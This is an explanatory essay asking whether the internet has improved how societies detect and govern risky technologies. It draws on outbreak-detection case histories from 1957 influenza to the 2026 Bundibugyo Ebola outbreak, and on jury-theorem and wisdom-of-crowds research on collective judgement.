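# Has the internet made societies better at governing risky technologies?

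## The claim and how it can be tested

Governing a risky technology means finding out what harm it can do, deciding how much of that harm to accept, and getting people and companies to act on the decision. Governments do part of this work through laws, agencies and courts. Scientists, journalists, campaigners and ordinary users do much of the rest, since they are often the first to notice a problem. Nearly all of this work depends on communication, so a large change in how people communicate could change how well societies govern risky technologies.

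The internet, and later social media, brought such a change. *Connectivity* is the cheap, fast exchange of information they allow among very many people. *Governing capacity* is a society's ability to notice a technology's risks, decide what to do and carry out the decision in time. Timing is included because a country that bans a poison forty years after doctors first described its effects has governed it, but badly. Writers on the subject disagree about whether more connectivity has brought more governing capacity, and one of them thought this was a bad question.

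### Optimists, pessimists and a third view

The neuroscientist David Eagleman gave the optimistic answer in a 2010 essay for the website Edge. He started from the fall of past empires and listed six ways in which a fast, vast communication network should make modern civilization luckier. Four of them bear directly on governing risk, while the other two, wider access to education and the energy saved by giving up paper, have little to do with it.

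In an epidemic, people who work from home meet fewer others, so the microbe reaches fewer hosts. Below a certain density of hosts the outbreak dies out, while supply chains keep running. On shared knowledge, Eagleman's example was smallpox inoculation, which people in India, China and Africa practised for at least a hundred years before Europeans learned of it. A discovery posted online spreads at once, in too many copies for a fire or an invader to destroy. On speed, he pointed to wildfires in California. Residents found that television stations were focusing on celebrity mansions, so they posted geotagged tweets and phone pictures, and the news travelled ahead of the fire. His last argument concerned censorship, which had weakened the Soviet Union, Romania and other states. Online, readers can reach every kind of source and judge the claims for themselves.

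The wildfire is an easy case for the claim. Everyone can see a fire, the people closest to it are the best witnesses, and each household can act on the news without the others. None of this is true of a chemical that slightly raises the risk of cancer over twenty years. Remote work helps only after somebody has decided to send workers home and the workers have agreed to go, which Covid-19 tested ten years later. The argument about censorship depends on separating honest postings from dishonest ones. Eagleman granted that some postings are "full of doctoring and dishonesty" but left the sorting to the reader, and much of the later criticism concerns that step.

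The best-known statement of the opposing view is *Stewardship of global collective behavior* (Bak-Coleman, Alfano and colleagues, 2021), by seventeen researchers in biology, psychology, climate science and other fields. They started from the study of collective behaviour, which explains what a group does by how its members produce and share information. They argue that companies developed today's communication systems largely for the "orthogonal purpose of keeping people engaged online", as Bak-Coleman and Bergstrom (2021) put it in *Reply to Cheong and Jones*, an answer to critics. There is no particular reason to expect a system tuned to sell advertising to produce good decisions about pandemics or the climate.

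Hendrix (2021), in *Study of Social Media, Collective Behavior Should be a 'Crisis Discipline,' Researchers*, quotes the original paper on how human groups have changed. Their scale has grown by a factor of a hundred million, and scale alone can alter a group's ability to decide accurately or to cooperate. The shape of their networks is also new, since for most of the human past a person had at most a few hundred meaningful contacts, nearly all of them close by. Messages used to become distorted as they passed from mouth to mouth, whereas digital copies stay perfect. People have also handed the search for information to feed algorithms, the software that chooses and orders the posts a social media user sees.

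The point about perfect copies conflicts with Eagleman's view that copying is a gain because good discoveries survive. The researchers cite work on schools of fish, in which noise and decay in the signal help stop false alarms from spreading. Perfect copying preserves false alarms along with discoveries, and we can't tell from either argument which effect is larger among humans.

The argument from purpose is also weaker than it sounds, because a commercial motive does not rule out a public benefit, though it does remove any presumption of one. Newspapers lived off advertising for a century and exposed plenty of scandals. Bak-Coleman and colleagues mostly claim ignorance rather than proven harm, writing of "poorly understood functional consequences". In a University of Washington press release, *Communication technology, study of collective behavior must be 'crisis discipline,' researchers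 argue* (2021), they add that even the people who build the platforms understand little of how their design choices affect collective behaviour.

They therefore call for a "crisis discipline", a field like conservation biology in which researchers must advise on steering a complex system before they fully understand it. When two critics urged an immediate reduction in the scale of social networks, Bak-Coleman and Bergstrom replied that sudden shocks to complex systems are a classic cause of cascading failure. They also doubted that scientists could win by speaking up more, because it was hard to imagine a louder or more united scientific response than the one to Covid-19, and that had still failed to mobilize political leaders and popular opinion. This account of the pandemic is too sweeping, since many governments did impose the measures that scientists asked for, but it is still a fair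 warning against equating the spread of a message with its effect.

Philip Agre, who studied information technology and institutions at the University of California, Los Angeles, would have objected to both camps. In *Real-Time Politics*, Agre (2002) argued that people take up a new technology to pursue goals their institutions have already given them. An institution here is any lasting arrangement of roles and rules, such as a political party, a profession or a court. The internet therefore "changes nothing on its own" but amplifies forces that already exist. In Agre's simplest example, the heaviest users of online political information were people who already cared about politics.

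Amplification can still change things. A force can grow strong enough to upset an old balance, and two amplified forces can work against each other. Cheaper opinion research lets rival candidates target voters in the middle, which should make elections closer. It also helps the party that controls redistricting draw safe seats, and Agre noted that this second effect far outweighed the first in American congressional elections. If the model applies to risk, an agency already eager to find hazards will find more of them with the internet's help, and an industry already eager to delay a rule will get better at delaying it.

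Agre also saw a drawback of shared knowledge that Eagleman had left out. Isolated communities miss good ideas but are also protected from other people's worst delusions. When legislators everywhere watch one another, they may make their laws more alike than any treaty could, leaving no variety of separate policy trials to compare. That loss could be serious for a new technology that no one yet knows how to regulate well.

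Agre concluded that the question of the internet's overall effect on the political process is "ill-posed", because so many people use the internet in so many ways that nobody has enough information to add up the effects. He recommended studying particular cases instead. One way to follow that advice is to split the work of governing into steps.

### From hazard to rule

| Step | What happens | What improvement would look like |
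|---|---|---|
| Detecting | Someone notices a harm, and the evidence reaches people who can check it | Less time between the first harm and the first credible warning, without a matching rise in false alarms |
| Judging together | Many people combine what they know into a view of the danger | Group estimates that later evidence bears out, and faster correction of mistakes |
| Trusting and following advice | The public hears a warning and decides whether to act on it | More people follow sound advice and fewer follow bad advice |
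| Arguing across political camps | Opponents dispute the risk and the remedy | Beliefs about the hazard follow the evidence more closely than they follow party |
| Deliberating | People weigh options and their costs | Participants learn something, and officials use what they recommend |
| Applying pressure | Citizens and groups push officials or companies to act | Pressure lasts long enough to move a decision, and falls on large risks before small ones |
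| Making rules | Legislatures and agencies write rules and enforce them | Less time between warning and binding rule, and a rule that still fits the technology when it takes effect |

Real cases do not always follow these steps in order. Agencies sometimes write a rule before anyone has deliberated, and a scandal can create pressure before the evidence is in. The list is still useful because an improvement at one step may not improve the overall result. Suppose detecting a hazard takes three years and everything after it takes ten. If connectivity cuts detection to one year, the total falls from thirteen years to eleven, a modest gain. But if the earlier, more public warning also sets the parties against each other and adds three years of deadlock, the total rises to fourteen, and society is worse off than before despite learning of the danger sooner.

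The three views conflict less than they seem to because they mostly concern different steps. Eagleman's examples are mostly about the first step. The worries of Bak-Coleman and colleagues concern the steps in the middle of the table, where people form beliefs and decide whom to trust. Agre's argument is strongest for the steps near the end, where institutions act. Agre pointed out that parties and legislatures not only relay opinions but also combine them into programmes and negotiate, which a faster channel does not do for them.

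### Why rules tend to come late

Two older ideas explain why people worried about the capacity to govern technology long before social media. The first is the pacing problem, which is that technology tends to change faster than the law that governs it. *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (Marchant, Allenby and Herkert, 2011) uses privacy law as its standard example. Legislators write a rule for current data practices, but the practices change and the wording no longer covers them.

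Missing information is only part of the problem. The same book describes a statute in which the US Congress tied clean-air requirements to a particular ozone standard but also told the Environmental Protection Agency to update that standard periodically. Anyone who read the whole law could have foreseen the conflict, so more connectivity would have added nothing.

Some delay is also sensible. According to the American Academy of Actuaries' *The Pacing Problem Unplugged*, regulators who wait avoid writing rules for an invention that soon fails, or rules that are too strict or too loose because nobody yet understands the technology. A society that regulated every new technology within a month would probably govern badly, even though it would score well on speed.

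But waiting also makes a technology harder to control, a problem the British scholar David Collingridge described in 1980. Under the Collingridge dilemma, a technology is easy to change while its effects are unknown and hard to change once they are known. Genus and Stirling's *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* quotes the original wording: "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow". In 1900, for example, a government could have steered the development of cars with little effort, but it had no good way to foresee what mass driving would do to cities. By the time congestion and accidents were plain, drivers depended on a vast stock of roads, car parks and repair shops. ACOLA's *Locked into the car* (2018) recounts how this infrastructure locked the technology in.

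The internet could ease one side of the dilemma by revealing a technology's harms earlier, while the technology is still easy to change. It could equally worsen the other side, since a product that spreads online may become indispensable in months instead of decades. Collingridge's own remedies mostly addressed this second side. Genus and Stirling list several, including keeping a range of technical options open so that society never depends on a single one, and managing how deeply a technology becomes entrenched. Engineers and governments still have to make such choices early, even if they learn of harms sooner.

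### What would count as evidence

Marchant's chapter in Marchant and colleagues reports that legislatures, agencies and courts have become slower to react in recent decades, a period that overlaps with the spread of the internet. This overlap doesn't show whether the internet caused the slowdown. The rich democracies all went online at roughly the same time, so there is no similar offline country to compare them with.

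Technologies also differ in how hard they are to govern. A chemical with five manufacturers and a cheap substitute is easier to ban than software that anyone can copy. If lawmakers dealt with the chemical in four years and the software in twelve, the gap may be due entirely to the technologies and not to how people communicated.

The news business, the political parties and trust in institutions also changed over this period, for separate reasons. According to Agre, 24-hour cable news, teams of tactical researchers and think tanks that produced arguments to order had already sped up political combat in the United States by 1992, when very few Americans were online. A study that credits the internet with the whole difference between the 1980s and the 2010s will wrongly include the effects of those changes.

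The American Academy of Arts & Sciences' *The Internet and Engaged Citizenship* names two further obstacles: the "pace of internet time", since platforms change while researchers are still studying them, and a "proprietary data gap", since companies keep much of the relevant data to themselves. It also notes that researchers have mostly tested how the average citizen comes across news, while polarization has grown most among politicians, organized groups and partisan media. This matters for governing because these groups have the most say over rules. Even if ordinary users hardly changed, a legislature may have changed a lot, as the paper in effect warns.

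No single method solves all these problems. Experiments give the best evidence of cause and effect. Researchers can alter the feeds of a random half of their volunteers for some weeks, or let some groups talk and keep others silent, and then compare beliefs, accuracy or hostility. Experiments therefore suit the steps of judging, arguing and deliberating. But everyone else's feed stays the same, so the results cannot show what would happen if the whole country's feeds changed and party leaders adapted.

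Natural experiments rely on accidents of history instead of random assignment by a researcher. If fast internet reaches one town years before its neighbour because of the terrain, a later difference in trust, voting or protest is probably partly due to the connection. Such studies cover whole communities over years, which makes them useful for questions about trust and pressure. They are nearly useless for studying effects on national rules, because a national law applies to both towns at the same time.

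The last step can be tested only by case comparisons, which follow similar hazards from first warning to binding law before and after the internet arrived. These comparisons are the weakest evidence about causes, because there are few cases and a careless selection can produce almost any answer. It helps to match the cases on difficulty and to trace each one through letters, hearings and drafts to find out what made officials act. When a law came late despite an early warning, those records can show at which step the delay occurred.

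## Detecting a hazard and sharing the evidence

Epidemics are the best test of whether the internet has improved the first step, detecting a hazard, because they happen often and have left dated records from before and after the internet. As with risky technologies, the first warning tends to embarrass someone with the power to suppress it. But an outbreak, like Eagleman's wildfire, becomes visible quickly and in one place, so the internet's record with epidemics is closer to a best case than an average one.

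### How a rumour becomes an alert

Health ministries used to learn of outbreaks mainly from doctors and laboratories, who sent reports up a hierarchy. Since the 1990s a second channel, event-based surveillance, has operated alongside this one. Analysts search news sites, social media and messages from informants for signs of unusual illness. The International Society for Infectious Diseases launched an early service, ProMED, in 1994. *Monitoring online media reports for early detection of unknown diseases* describes ProMED as a worldwide network of experts who produce and share checked reports on a common platform.

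Canada's Global Public Health Intelligence Network (GPHIN) followed in 1997 and relied more on software. Programs selected articles by keyword, eventually in nine languages, and analysts working around the clock sorted the results, according to *Landscape of international event-based biosurveillance*. The World Health Organization (WHO) now promotes a larger system, Epidemic Intelligence from Open Sources (EIOS). More than 125 member states use it, as Down To Earth reported in *WHO pandemic hub aims to detect new outbreaks within 24 hours* (2026).

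*Design and implementation of an evaluation framework* (Martín-Sánchez, Esquevin and colleagues, 2026) describes in unusual detail how Germany's public health institute, the Robert Koch Institute, did this work each day. In 2023, one officer read the new EIOS articles from 56 chosen sources every weekday morning, looking for events that were serious, unusual, likely to cross borders, likely to disrupt travel and trade, or prominent in the German media. Each event was then checked against official sources and assessed for what it meant for Germany. At a daily meeting, colleagues decided which of those that passed to include in the report to the health ministry.

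Over two weeks in July 2023, the team reported twenty signals, sixteen of which it found through EIOS. The researchers also tried a list of more than a thousand sources. Using the longer list, they found slightly more signals, slightly faster, but the number of articles to screen rose from 1,138 to 35,546. At half a minute each, that is nearly 300 hours of reading in two weeks. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre found that AI pulls scattered outbreak reports together faster than manual review, but its *AI can improve disease surveillance in Europe, but human oversight remains essential* (2026) advises against using such tools unsupervised.

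Software helps less with the next stage, finding out whether a rumour is true. In October 2020 local media in South Sudan reported three sudden deaths with bleeding, which raised fears of Ebola. Analysts asked contacts in the region about the reports through EpiCore, a network built for checking rumours. The contacts confirmed the deaths and said the bodies had been buried before anyone could take samples. They also said that three living patients with similar symptoms had tested negative, which calmed the fears, according to *Using EpiCore to Enable Rapid Verification of Potential Health Threats*.

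In *Early Detection of Public Health Emergencies of International Concern*, Rolland, Lazarus and colleagues (2020) reviewed 371 ProMED reports of undiagnosed disease from 2007 to 2018 and found a later diagnosis for only 34%. Some of the rest were probably minor, but an official reading such a report on the day it appears cannot tell whether it is one of those.

There is decent but patchy evidence that online systems detect outbreaks early. *Use of Unstructured Event-Based Reports for Global Infectious Disease Surveillance* reports that GPHIN was first to pick up 56% of the 578 outbreaks WHO verified between July 1998 and August 2001. *Event-based surveillance in Republic of Korea* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports that South Korea's national agency identified 425 events from 99,945 articles in five months of 2023. The agency caught eight of them before WHO listed them, by 20 days on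 average. That lead probably overstates the gain, since WHO often knows about an outbreak before it publishes a notice. *Global Capacity for Emerging Infectious Disease Detection, 1996–2014* (Kluberg, Mekaru and colleagues, 2016) found that outbreaks were gradually discovered and communicated to the public faster, though progress slowed towards the end of the period.

### Influenza in 1957

In 1957, a virologist detected an influenza pandemic from a newspaper report. A new strain had appeared in Yunnan, in south-west China, in February and spread to Hong Kong in April, according to *Reviewing the History of Pandemic Influenza*. The People's Republic of China was not in the WHO, and the outside world heard little for about two months. On 17 April, The New York Times reported an epidemic in Hong Kong that had affected some 250,000 people. Maurice Hilleman, a virologist at the Walter Reed Army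 Institute of Research in Washington, read the article, judged from the numbers that a pandemic had begun, and asked for a sample.

*Influenza Pandemics of the 20th Century* reports that three weeks passed before anyone recovered the virus and sent it to Walter Reed. Only people over 70 turned out to have encountered anything like it before. Vaccine makers had the virus by mid-May, and later that month Hilleman publicly predicted that the pandemic would reach the United States when the new school year began. Volunteers at military bases received the first trial doses in late July, and vaccination of the wider public began around September.

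This case favors the pre-internet world because influenza vaccine was already a known product. Dowdle (2006), in *Influenza Pandemic Periodicity, Virus Recycling, and the Art of Risk Assessment*, dates the first successful large field trials to 1943, and American manufacturers had held commercial licences since 1945, according to *New York State Emergency Preparedness and Response to Influenza Pandemics 1918–2018*. The manufacturers had to put a new strain through their existing process of growing virus in fertilized hens' eggs.

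Even so, the American epidemic peaked in October, before most people could get a dose. According to *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program*, US government advisers who reviewed earlier pandemics in 1976 concluded that none had left enough time to make vaccine on a large scale.

### SARS in 2002–03

GPHIN usually gets the credit for detecting SARS, a deadly new pneumonia from Guangdong province in southern China, on 27 November 2002. By the Chinese health ministry's later dating, the outbreak was then less than two weeks old. But Heymann and Rodier (2004), writing from inside WHO in *Global Surveillance, National Surveillance, and SARS*, write that the media reports described influenza, which was probably circulating in Guangdong at the same time as the first SARS cases.

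WHO asked China for information on 5 and 11 December. China replied on 12 December that 22 of 23 influenza samples were an ordinary type B and that the number of cases was normal for the season. WHO found this reassuring, but it had asked about the wrong disease, so the reply may have been accurate.

The next signals arrived on 10 February 2003, when ProMED published a reader's question about rumours of deaths and closed hospitals in Guangzhou, the provincial capital, and WHO's Beijing office received an e-mail about an infectious disease said to have killed more than 100 people. On 11 February the ministry reported 300 cases and five deaths. The same day, city officials told the press that the outbreak had been going on for more than a month. The timing suggests that the rumours helped force the disclosure, though officials may have been preparing one anyway. WHO issued its global alert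 on 12 March, after the disease had reached Hong Kong and Hanoi.

From then on, the internet clearly helped. *SARS and Population Health Technology* reports that WHO recruited 11 laboratories in nine countries, which exchanged microscope images, genetic sequences and test results by e-mail and on a secure website. Laboratories published the virus's genome in mid-April. Isolating patients, tracing contacts and issuing travel advice ended transmission, and WHO declared the outbreak contained on 5 July. Vaccines played no part, since the first human trial did not start until May 2004, in China. With almost no disease left to prevent, no SARS vaccine reached the market.

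### Covid-19 in 2019–20

The open web held hardly any trace of Covid-19 until the last days of December 2019. *Using Open-Source Intelligence to Detect Early Signals of COVID-19 in China* counted 11 reports of pneumonia from October to December, compared with 12 in the same months of 2018. One item, dated 26 December, was headed "One sample is suspected as novel coronavirus", but its link later stopped working.

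On 30 December, internal notices from Wuhan's health commission leaked onto Chinese social media, and Li Wenliang, an eye doctor in the city, warned former classmates in a private chat. Just before midnight in New York, ProMED posted a request for information. By 31 December local media were reporting at least 27 cases, and WHO had seen the news online.

GPHIN, which had performed so well in 2002, missed the early signs of COVID-19. *Connections between health research systems and decision-making spaces* reports that its capacity had declined since 2010, as the government questioned its purpose and turned it towards risks inside Canada. *Canada's Decentralized "Human-Driven" Approach During the Early COVID-19 Pandemic* also attributes the failure to an outdated algorithm and limited data. It credits BlueDot, a private Canadian company, with the first warning, though ProMED's post came at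 about the same time. Far more news was online in 2019 than in 2002, but the Canadian government had become less interested in monitoring it, which fits Agre's view that the internet amplifies what institutions already want to do.

The genome became public later than the rumour did. A commercial laboratory in Guangzhou had most of the sequence by 27 December, and several state laboratories had complete sequences in the first days of January. On 3 January China's National Health Commission forbade laboratories to publish on the virus without permission. The Associated Press (2020) reported in *China delayed releasing coronavirus info, frustrating WHO* that the sequences then went unpublished for more than a week. Zhang Yongzhen's team in Shanghai finished its own sequence on 5 January, and Edward Holmes, a colleague of Zhang's in Sydney, posted it on an open website on 11 January.

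Two days later, the US National Institutes of Health and Moderna had settled the design of a vaccine. Their messenger RNA vaccine carried instructions for making one viral protein, so the designers needed only the genome sequence. They also knew, from years of work on related coronaviruses, how to hold that protein in the right shape. The first volunteer received a dose on 16 March. On 8 December, after trials with tens of thousands of people, Britain began vaccinating the public with a similar vaccine from Pfizer and BioNTech.

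### Which delays disappeared

| | Influenza, 1957 | SARS, 2002–03 | Covid-19, 2019–20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First public signal | 17 April 1957, newspaper | 27 November 2002, online media reports | 30 December 2019, leaked notices and ProMED |
| Wide warning | About 5 weeks (Hilleman's prediction) | 105 days (WHO global alert) | 6 days (first WHO notice); 31 days (WHO declares an emergency) |
| Vaccine candidate | About 4 weeks (strain with manufacturers) | About a year (first published tests in monkeys) | 14 days |
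| First trial doses | About 14 weeks | About 18 months | 11 weeks |
| First doses for the public after trials | About 5 months | Never | 344 days |

The time from first signal to first trial dose was only about three weeks shorter in 2020 than in 1957, and the public waited more than twice as long for a Covid-19 vaccine as it had for an influenza vaccine. Most of the difference in the public's wait arose because no company had ever licensed a coronavirus vaccine or a messenger RNA vaccine. The starting points also differ, and earlier detection makes the wait that follows look longer. Hilleman's count starts after a quarter of a million people in one city had been ill, whereas the SARS count starts with a few scattered cases.

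The internet has most clearly saved time in sharing evidence. Hilleman needed a sample of the virus, which took three weeks to obtain. In 2020, any laboratory in the world could download the virus's genetic sequence and work from that. WHO published instructions for a diagnostic test on 13 January, long before most countries had a patient to test.

The internet has done more to expose outbreaks than to release the detailed evidence about them. A doctor with a phone can reveal that an outbreak exists, and news of the Wuhan outbreak reached people abroad within hours of the internal notices. Detailed evidence is harder to leak because few people hold it and officials know who they are. The virus's genome stayed hidden for two weeks, and Chinese authorities did not publicly confirm until 20 January that the virus was spreading between people.

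Publishing the genome on 27 December would have started vaccine design 15 days sooner, a small part of the 344 days, most of which went on trials and manufacture. The delay could have mattered a great deal for containment, though, because doctors can't tell who has the disease without a test, and an outbreak whose cases double every six days grows five- to sixfold in 15 days.

### Papers before peer review

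Scientists shared their results almost as quickly as their sequences, often as preprints, which are papers posted online before other experts have reviewed them for a journal. *The evolving role of preprints in the dissemination of COVID-19 research* (Fraser et al., 2021) counted more than 125,000 scientific articles on Covid-19 within ten months of the first confirmed case, over 30,000 of them on preprint servers. Covid-19 preprints that reached a journal typically took a little over two months to do so, compared with nearly four for other subjects. Even with this faster publication, preprints gave readers the results about two months earlier than journals did.

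Sharing results before journal publication can get a treatment to patients weeks earlier. In June 2020 the British RECOVERY trial found that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, cut deaths among COVID-19 patients on ventilators by about a third. The investigators announced the result on 16 June and posted a preprint six days later. When the journal version came out on 17 July, British hospitals had already been using the drug for a month.

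Haste did make some research less reliable. *Tracking changes between preprint posting and journal publication during a pandemic* (Brierley et al., 2022) compared early preprints with their published versions. The conclusions in the abstract had changed in 17.2% of Covid-19 papers and 7.2% of others, though most changes did not alter the main finding. These figures probably understate how unreliable preprints are in general, because the comparison covers only papers that a journal had accepted by the end of April 2020. The worst preprints are never accepted. One of them, an Egyptian trial that reported huge benefits from the antiparasitic drug ivermectin, stayed online for about eight months before the preprint server withdrew it over doubts about its data.

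Peer review did not guarantee reliable evidence either. In May 2020 The Lancet published a study that linked hydroxychloroquine, an antimalarial drug, to higher death rates in Covid-19 patients, and WHO paused part of a trial because of it. The journal retracted the paper within two weeks, after the company that supplied the hospital records refused to let auditors see them. In both cases, outside scientists had raised concerns after examining the underlying data or asking to see it. This supports making data open whether or not a paper has passed peer review.

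### Ebola in 2026

The tools are now far more widespread than in 2019. EIOS runs in 44 of the 47 countries of WHO's African region and scans news, social media and, in some places, local radio. Etien Luc Koua, who manages the region's surveillance, said in ICT&health's *How data and AI help detect and fight Ebola outbreaks* (2026) that such work had cut the time to detect an outbreak from seven days to two. But a rare and dangerous outbreak can still go unnoticed while the regional average improves, as happened in the Democratic Republic of the Congo that year.

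The outbreak of Bundibugyo virus, a rare species of Ebola, probably began in February. According to a Deutsche Welle article in allAfrica's *Congo-Brazzaville* (2026), a Red Cross report described widespread fear around the mining town of Mongbwalu from 30 March, after a series of deaths. Some early patients were diagnosed with malaria or typhus. Akem and Oben (2026), in *Operational epidemiology of the early phase of the 2026 Bundibugyo virus disease*, date the first documented alert on social media to 5 May, five weeks after the fear began. Official notification followed on 8 May, laboratory detection on 14 May and a public declaration on 15 May.

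Unsuitable equipment and long-distance transport delayed laboratory detection until nine days after the social media alert. The provincial laboratory tested 20 samples with equipment designed for the more common Zaire species of Ebola, and all came back negative. Staff then had to send samples to Kinshasa, a journey of about 3,000 kilometres according to *Known pathogen, unprepared system* (Akande, Bright and colleagues, 2026). The national laboratory there identified the virus by sequencing within 16 hours. Manufacturers began adapting their tests within a week of the sequence's publication, but WHO did not list the first adapted test for emergency use until 2 July.

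Lost funding may also have delayed detection. In 2025 the United States dismantled its aid agency, USAID, which had paid for disease surveillance in eastern Congo. In *The cost of blind spots*, Mirugwe (2026) notes that the median time to detect an outbreak in WHO's African region was eight days in 2017–2019, far less than in this case. He calls the link between the closure and the delay circumstantial, since war and remoteness also slow detection and nobody has published figures on which local programmes stopped.

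By 6 October the country had recorded 8,728 confirmed cases and 4,205 deaths, according to WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026). Six days later WHO announced a plan for every country to be able to detect new health threats within 24 hours by 2030. That same month Nigeria found its first Ebola patient in over a decade. The patient was tested 13 days after falling ill, according to The Straits Times's *Late detection in Nigeria raises alarm as Ebola spreads across Africa* (2026), although the epidemic had been world news for five months.

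## How connected groups reach a judgement

Knowing that a hazard exists is rarely enough to judge how serious it is. A factory nurse may have seen four workers with the same rash, a chemist may know of a similar compound that proved harmless, and a neighbour may have read something alarming. Somebody has to combine this information to judge the danger. The internet lets far more people take part, and there is an old mathematical argument that this should make the judgement more accurate.

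### Why a majority can beat its members

The French mathematician Condorcet published the jury theorem in 1785. Suppose a group votes on a question with two possible answers, one of them correct, such as whether a chemical causes cancer. Each member has the same chance of being right, which is above one half, and the members' mistakes are independent, so learning that one person is wrong gives no clue about anyone else. Under these conditions, the majority's chance of being right rises towards 100% as the group grows.

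Suppose each voter independently has a 60% chance of being right. In a group of three, all three are right 21.6% of the time and exactly two are right 43.2% of the time, so the majority is right about 65% of the time. The majority is right about 75% of the time in a group of 11, and about 98% of the time in a group of 101. Even if each voter has only a 51% chance of being right, the majority in a group of 10,001 is right about 98% of the time. If the same assumptions held for a network of millions, its majority would judge almost any danger correctly.

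The same arithmetic can make a group less accurate than its members. If misleading evidence leaves each voter right only 40% of the time, the majority in a group of 101 is right about 2% of the time.

Independence is the hardest condition to meet. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that people's opinions may not be independent even if they never influence one another. Two jurors who never speak still hear the same witness, and if the witness lies convincingly, both will probably be wrong. Similarly, all the doctors who read The Lancet's 2020 study of hydroxychloroquine were relying on one company's hospital records.

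### What shared sources cost

Suppose n people estimate a quantity, such as the number of illnesses a chemical will cause, and someone averages their answers. If the errors are independent, the variance of the average (a measure of how far it tends to stray) is the variance of a single estimate divided by n. Now let the errors have an average correlation of r, where 0 means they are unrelated and 1 means everyone makes the same mistake. The variance of the average grows by a factor of 1 + (n − 1)r, so the n opinions carry only as much information as

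n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent ones. For 1,000 people and a correlation of 0.1, that is 1,000 divided by 100.9, or about 10.

| People asked | Independent opinions if r = 0.01 | If r = 0.1 | If r = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.2 | 5.3 | 2.7 |
| 1,000 | 91 | 9.9 | 3.3 |
| 1,000,000 | 100 | 10 | 3.3 |

A crowd of any size is worth at most 1/r independent opinions, where r is the correlation between its members' opinions. At a correlation of 0.1, expanding the crowd from a thousand people to a million adds almost nothing, while halving the correlation nearly doubles its value. Connectivity lets more people contribute, but it probably also raises the correlation, because more of them read the same reports and one another's reactions.

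The formula assumes that all the estimates count equally, that everyone's errors are about the same size, and that the errors aren't biased in the same direction. If everybody underestimates a risk by half, averaging doesn't correct the mistake. The formula is only a rough guide for yes-or-no votes, but it suggests that a thousand voters who are each right 60% of the time, with a correlation of 0.1, would decide about as well as the independent jury of 11. The 0.1 is only an illustration, because nobody has measured this correlation for public opinion on a new technology.

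*Jury Theorems* presents a version of the theorem that allows for shared evidence and has a similar limit. Larger groups are still more reliable, but their reliability levels off at roughly the probability that the evidence supports the correct answer.

Sharing also has a benefit, because each person learns from the others' sources. Suppose 101 independent voters are each right 60% of the time, so their majority is right 98% of the time. They then share everything they know until each is right 80% of the time, but they all give the same answer. The majority is now right only 80% of the time, so the group has become less accurate even though each member has become more accurate. Real groups stop well short of complete agreement, so only experiments can show which effect is larger.

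### When people see each other's estimates

Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011), in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, tested 144 students in Zurich, in groups of 12. Each student sat alone at a computer and answered six factual questions five times each, such as how many murders Switzerland had registered in 2006. For two of the questions they saw none of the others' answers, for two they saw the group's average after each round, and for two they saw every individual answer. The researchers paid for accuracy, up to 1.40 Swiss francs for an estimate within 10% of the truth, and paid nothing for agreeing with the group.

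The students' first guesses were fairly accurate when combined sensibly. The true number of murders was 198. The ordinary average of the first guesses was 838, because a few people guessed enormous numbers, but the median was 170. The researchers therefore used the geometric mean, which gives extreme guesses less weight and was 174.

When students could see other answers, the diversity of their estimates fell sharply, but the error of the combined estimate changed only slightly. The right number also tended to lie nearer the edge of the range of answers. Working outwards from the middle estimates, an observer had to include about one more on each side than in groups that saw no other answers before the range contained the right number. Yet the students who had seen other answers became more confident in their own.

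Lorenz and colleagues use an identity that makes the result look less bleak. If errors are squared, the average individual error equals the error of the group's average plus the group's diversity. Suppose two people guess 80 and 140 when the truth is 100. Their squared errors are 400 and 1,600, which average 1,000. The group's average is 110, with a squared error of 100, and the remaining 900 is diversity. So if diversity falls and the group's error stays the same, the average individual error must have fallen too. Some of the students' extra confidence was therefore justified. But an official who gets similar answers from twelve advisers would be wrong to treat their agreement as proof.

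*Network dynamics of social influence in the wisdom of crowds* (Becker, Brackbill and Centola, 2017) reports a more hopeful result. The researchers recruited people online for an "Intelligence Game" with questions such as how many calories a food contained. They randomly assigned some people to a decentralized network, in which everyone had equal influence, and others to a centralized one, in which a single person's answers reached everybody. A control group saw no one else's answers. Everyone first answered alone and then had chances to revise. The decentralized groups became reliably more accurate, while the centralized groups became more likely to move further from the truth.

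A decentralized group's average guess can improve if the people who start near the truth change their answers less than the rest. Suppose the truth is 100 and two people guess 90 and 200, for an average of 145. The first moves a tenth of the way to that average and the second moves half of the way. Their new answers are 95.5 and 172.5, which lowers the average to 134. In a centralized group, improvement depends on whether the central person moves the others toward the truth.

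Still, the shape of the network can't be the whole explanation, because nobody dominated the Zurich groups either, yet they barely improved. Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 participants and found that the effect of social influence also depends on how the first guesses are spread. In a small example from the Zurich data, the group average shown to students was usually much too high, but most of them had guessed too low, so it pulled them towards the truth by accident.

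*Effects of Social Influence on the Wisdom of Crowds* (2012) uses a simple mathematical model to reproduce an earlier experiment. It calls the general question of whether social influence helps "ill-defined", because the answer depends on how diverse and accurate the group is to begin with. Agre used almost the same word for the question of how the internet affects politics overall.

### Fast networks and early agreement

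Finding the cause of a disease or a safe design for a reactor is harder than guessing a number, because the group has to search among many possibilities. Fast communication across a network can be a drawback in such a search.

In 2007 David Lazer and Allan Friedman simulated such a search. Each agent held a solution made up of many yes-or-no choices, and improving one choice could make another worse. In every round an agent looked at its contacts' solutions and copied the best one if it was better than its own. Otherwise it tried a small change to its own solution. When every agent could see all the others, the best early solution spread at once, so the group did better at first but had little variety left to improve on. When agents could see only their near neighbours, good solutions spread slowly enough for other agents to find better ones, and the group did better in the long run.

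The philosopher Kevin Zollman found a similar effect in models of scientists who choose between two treatments, one slightly better than the other, without knowing which is better. Each scientist uses the treatment that looks better so far and learns from their own results and those of colleagues. If the better treatment has a run of bad luck, everyone in a fully connected community hears about it and abandons it, so no one collects the data that would correct the mistake. In a sparse network, some scientists miss the bad news and keep testing the treatment, so the community takes longer to agree but agrees on the right treatment more often. The danger is greatest when there are few scientists, the treatments are nearly equal and samples are small, because large samples rarely mislead everyone at once.

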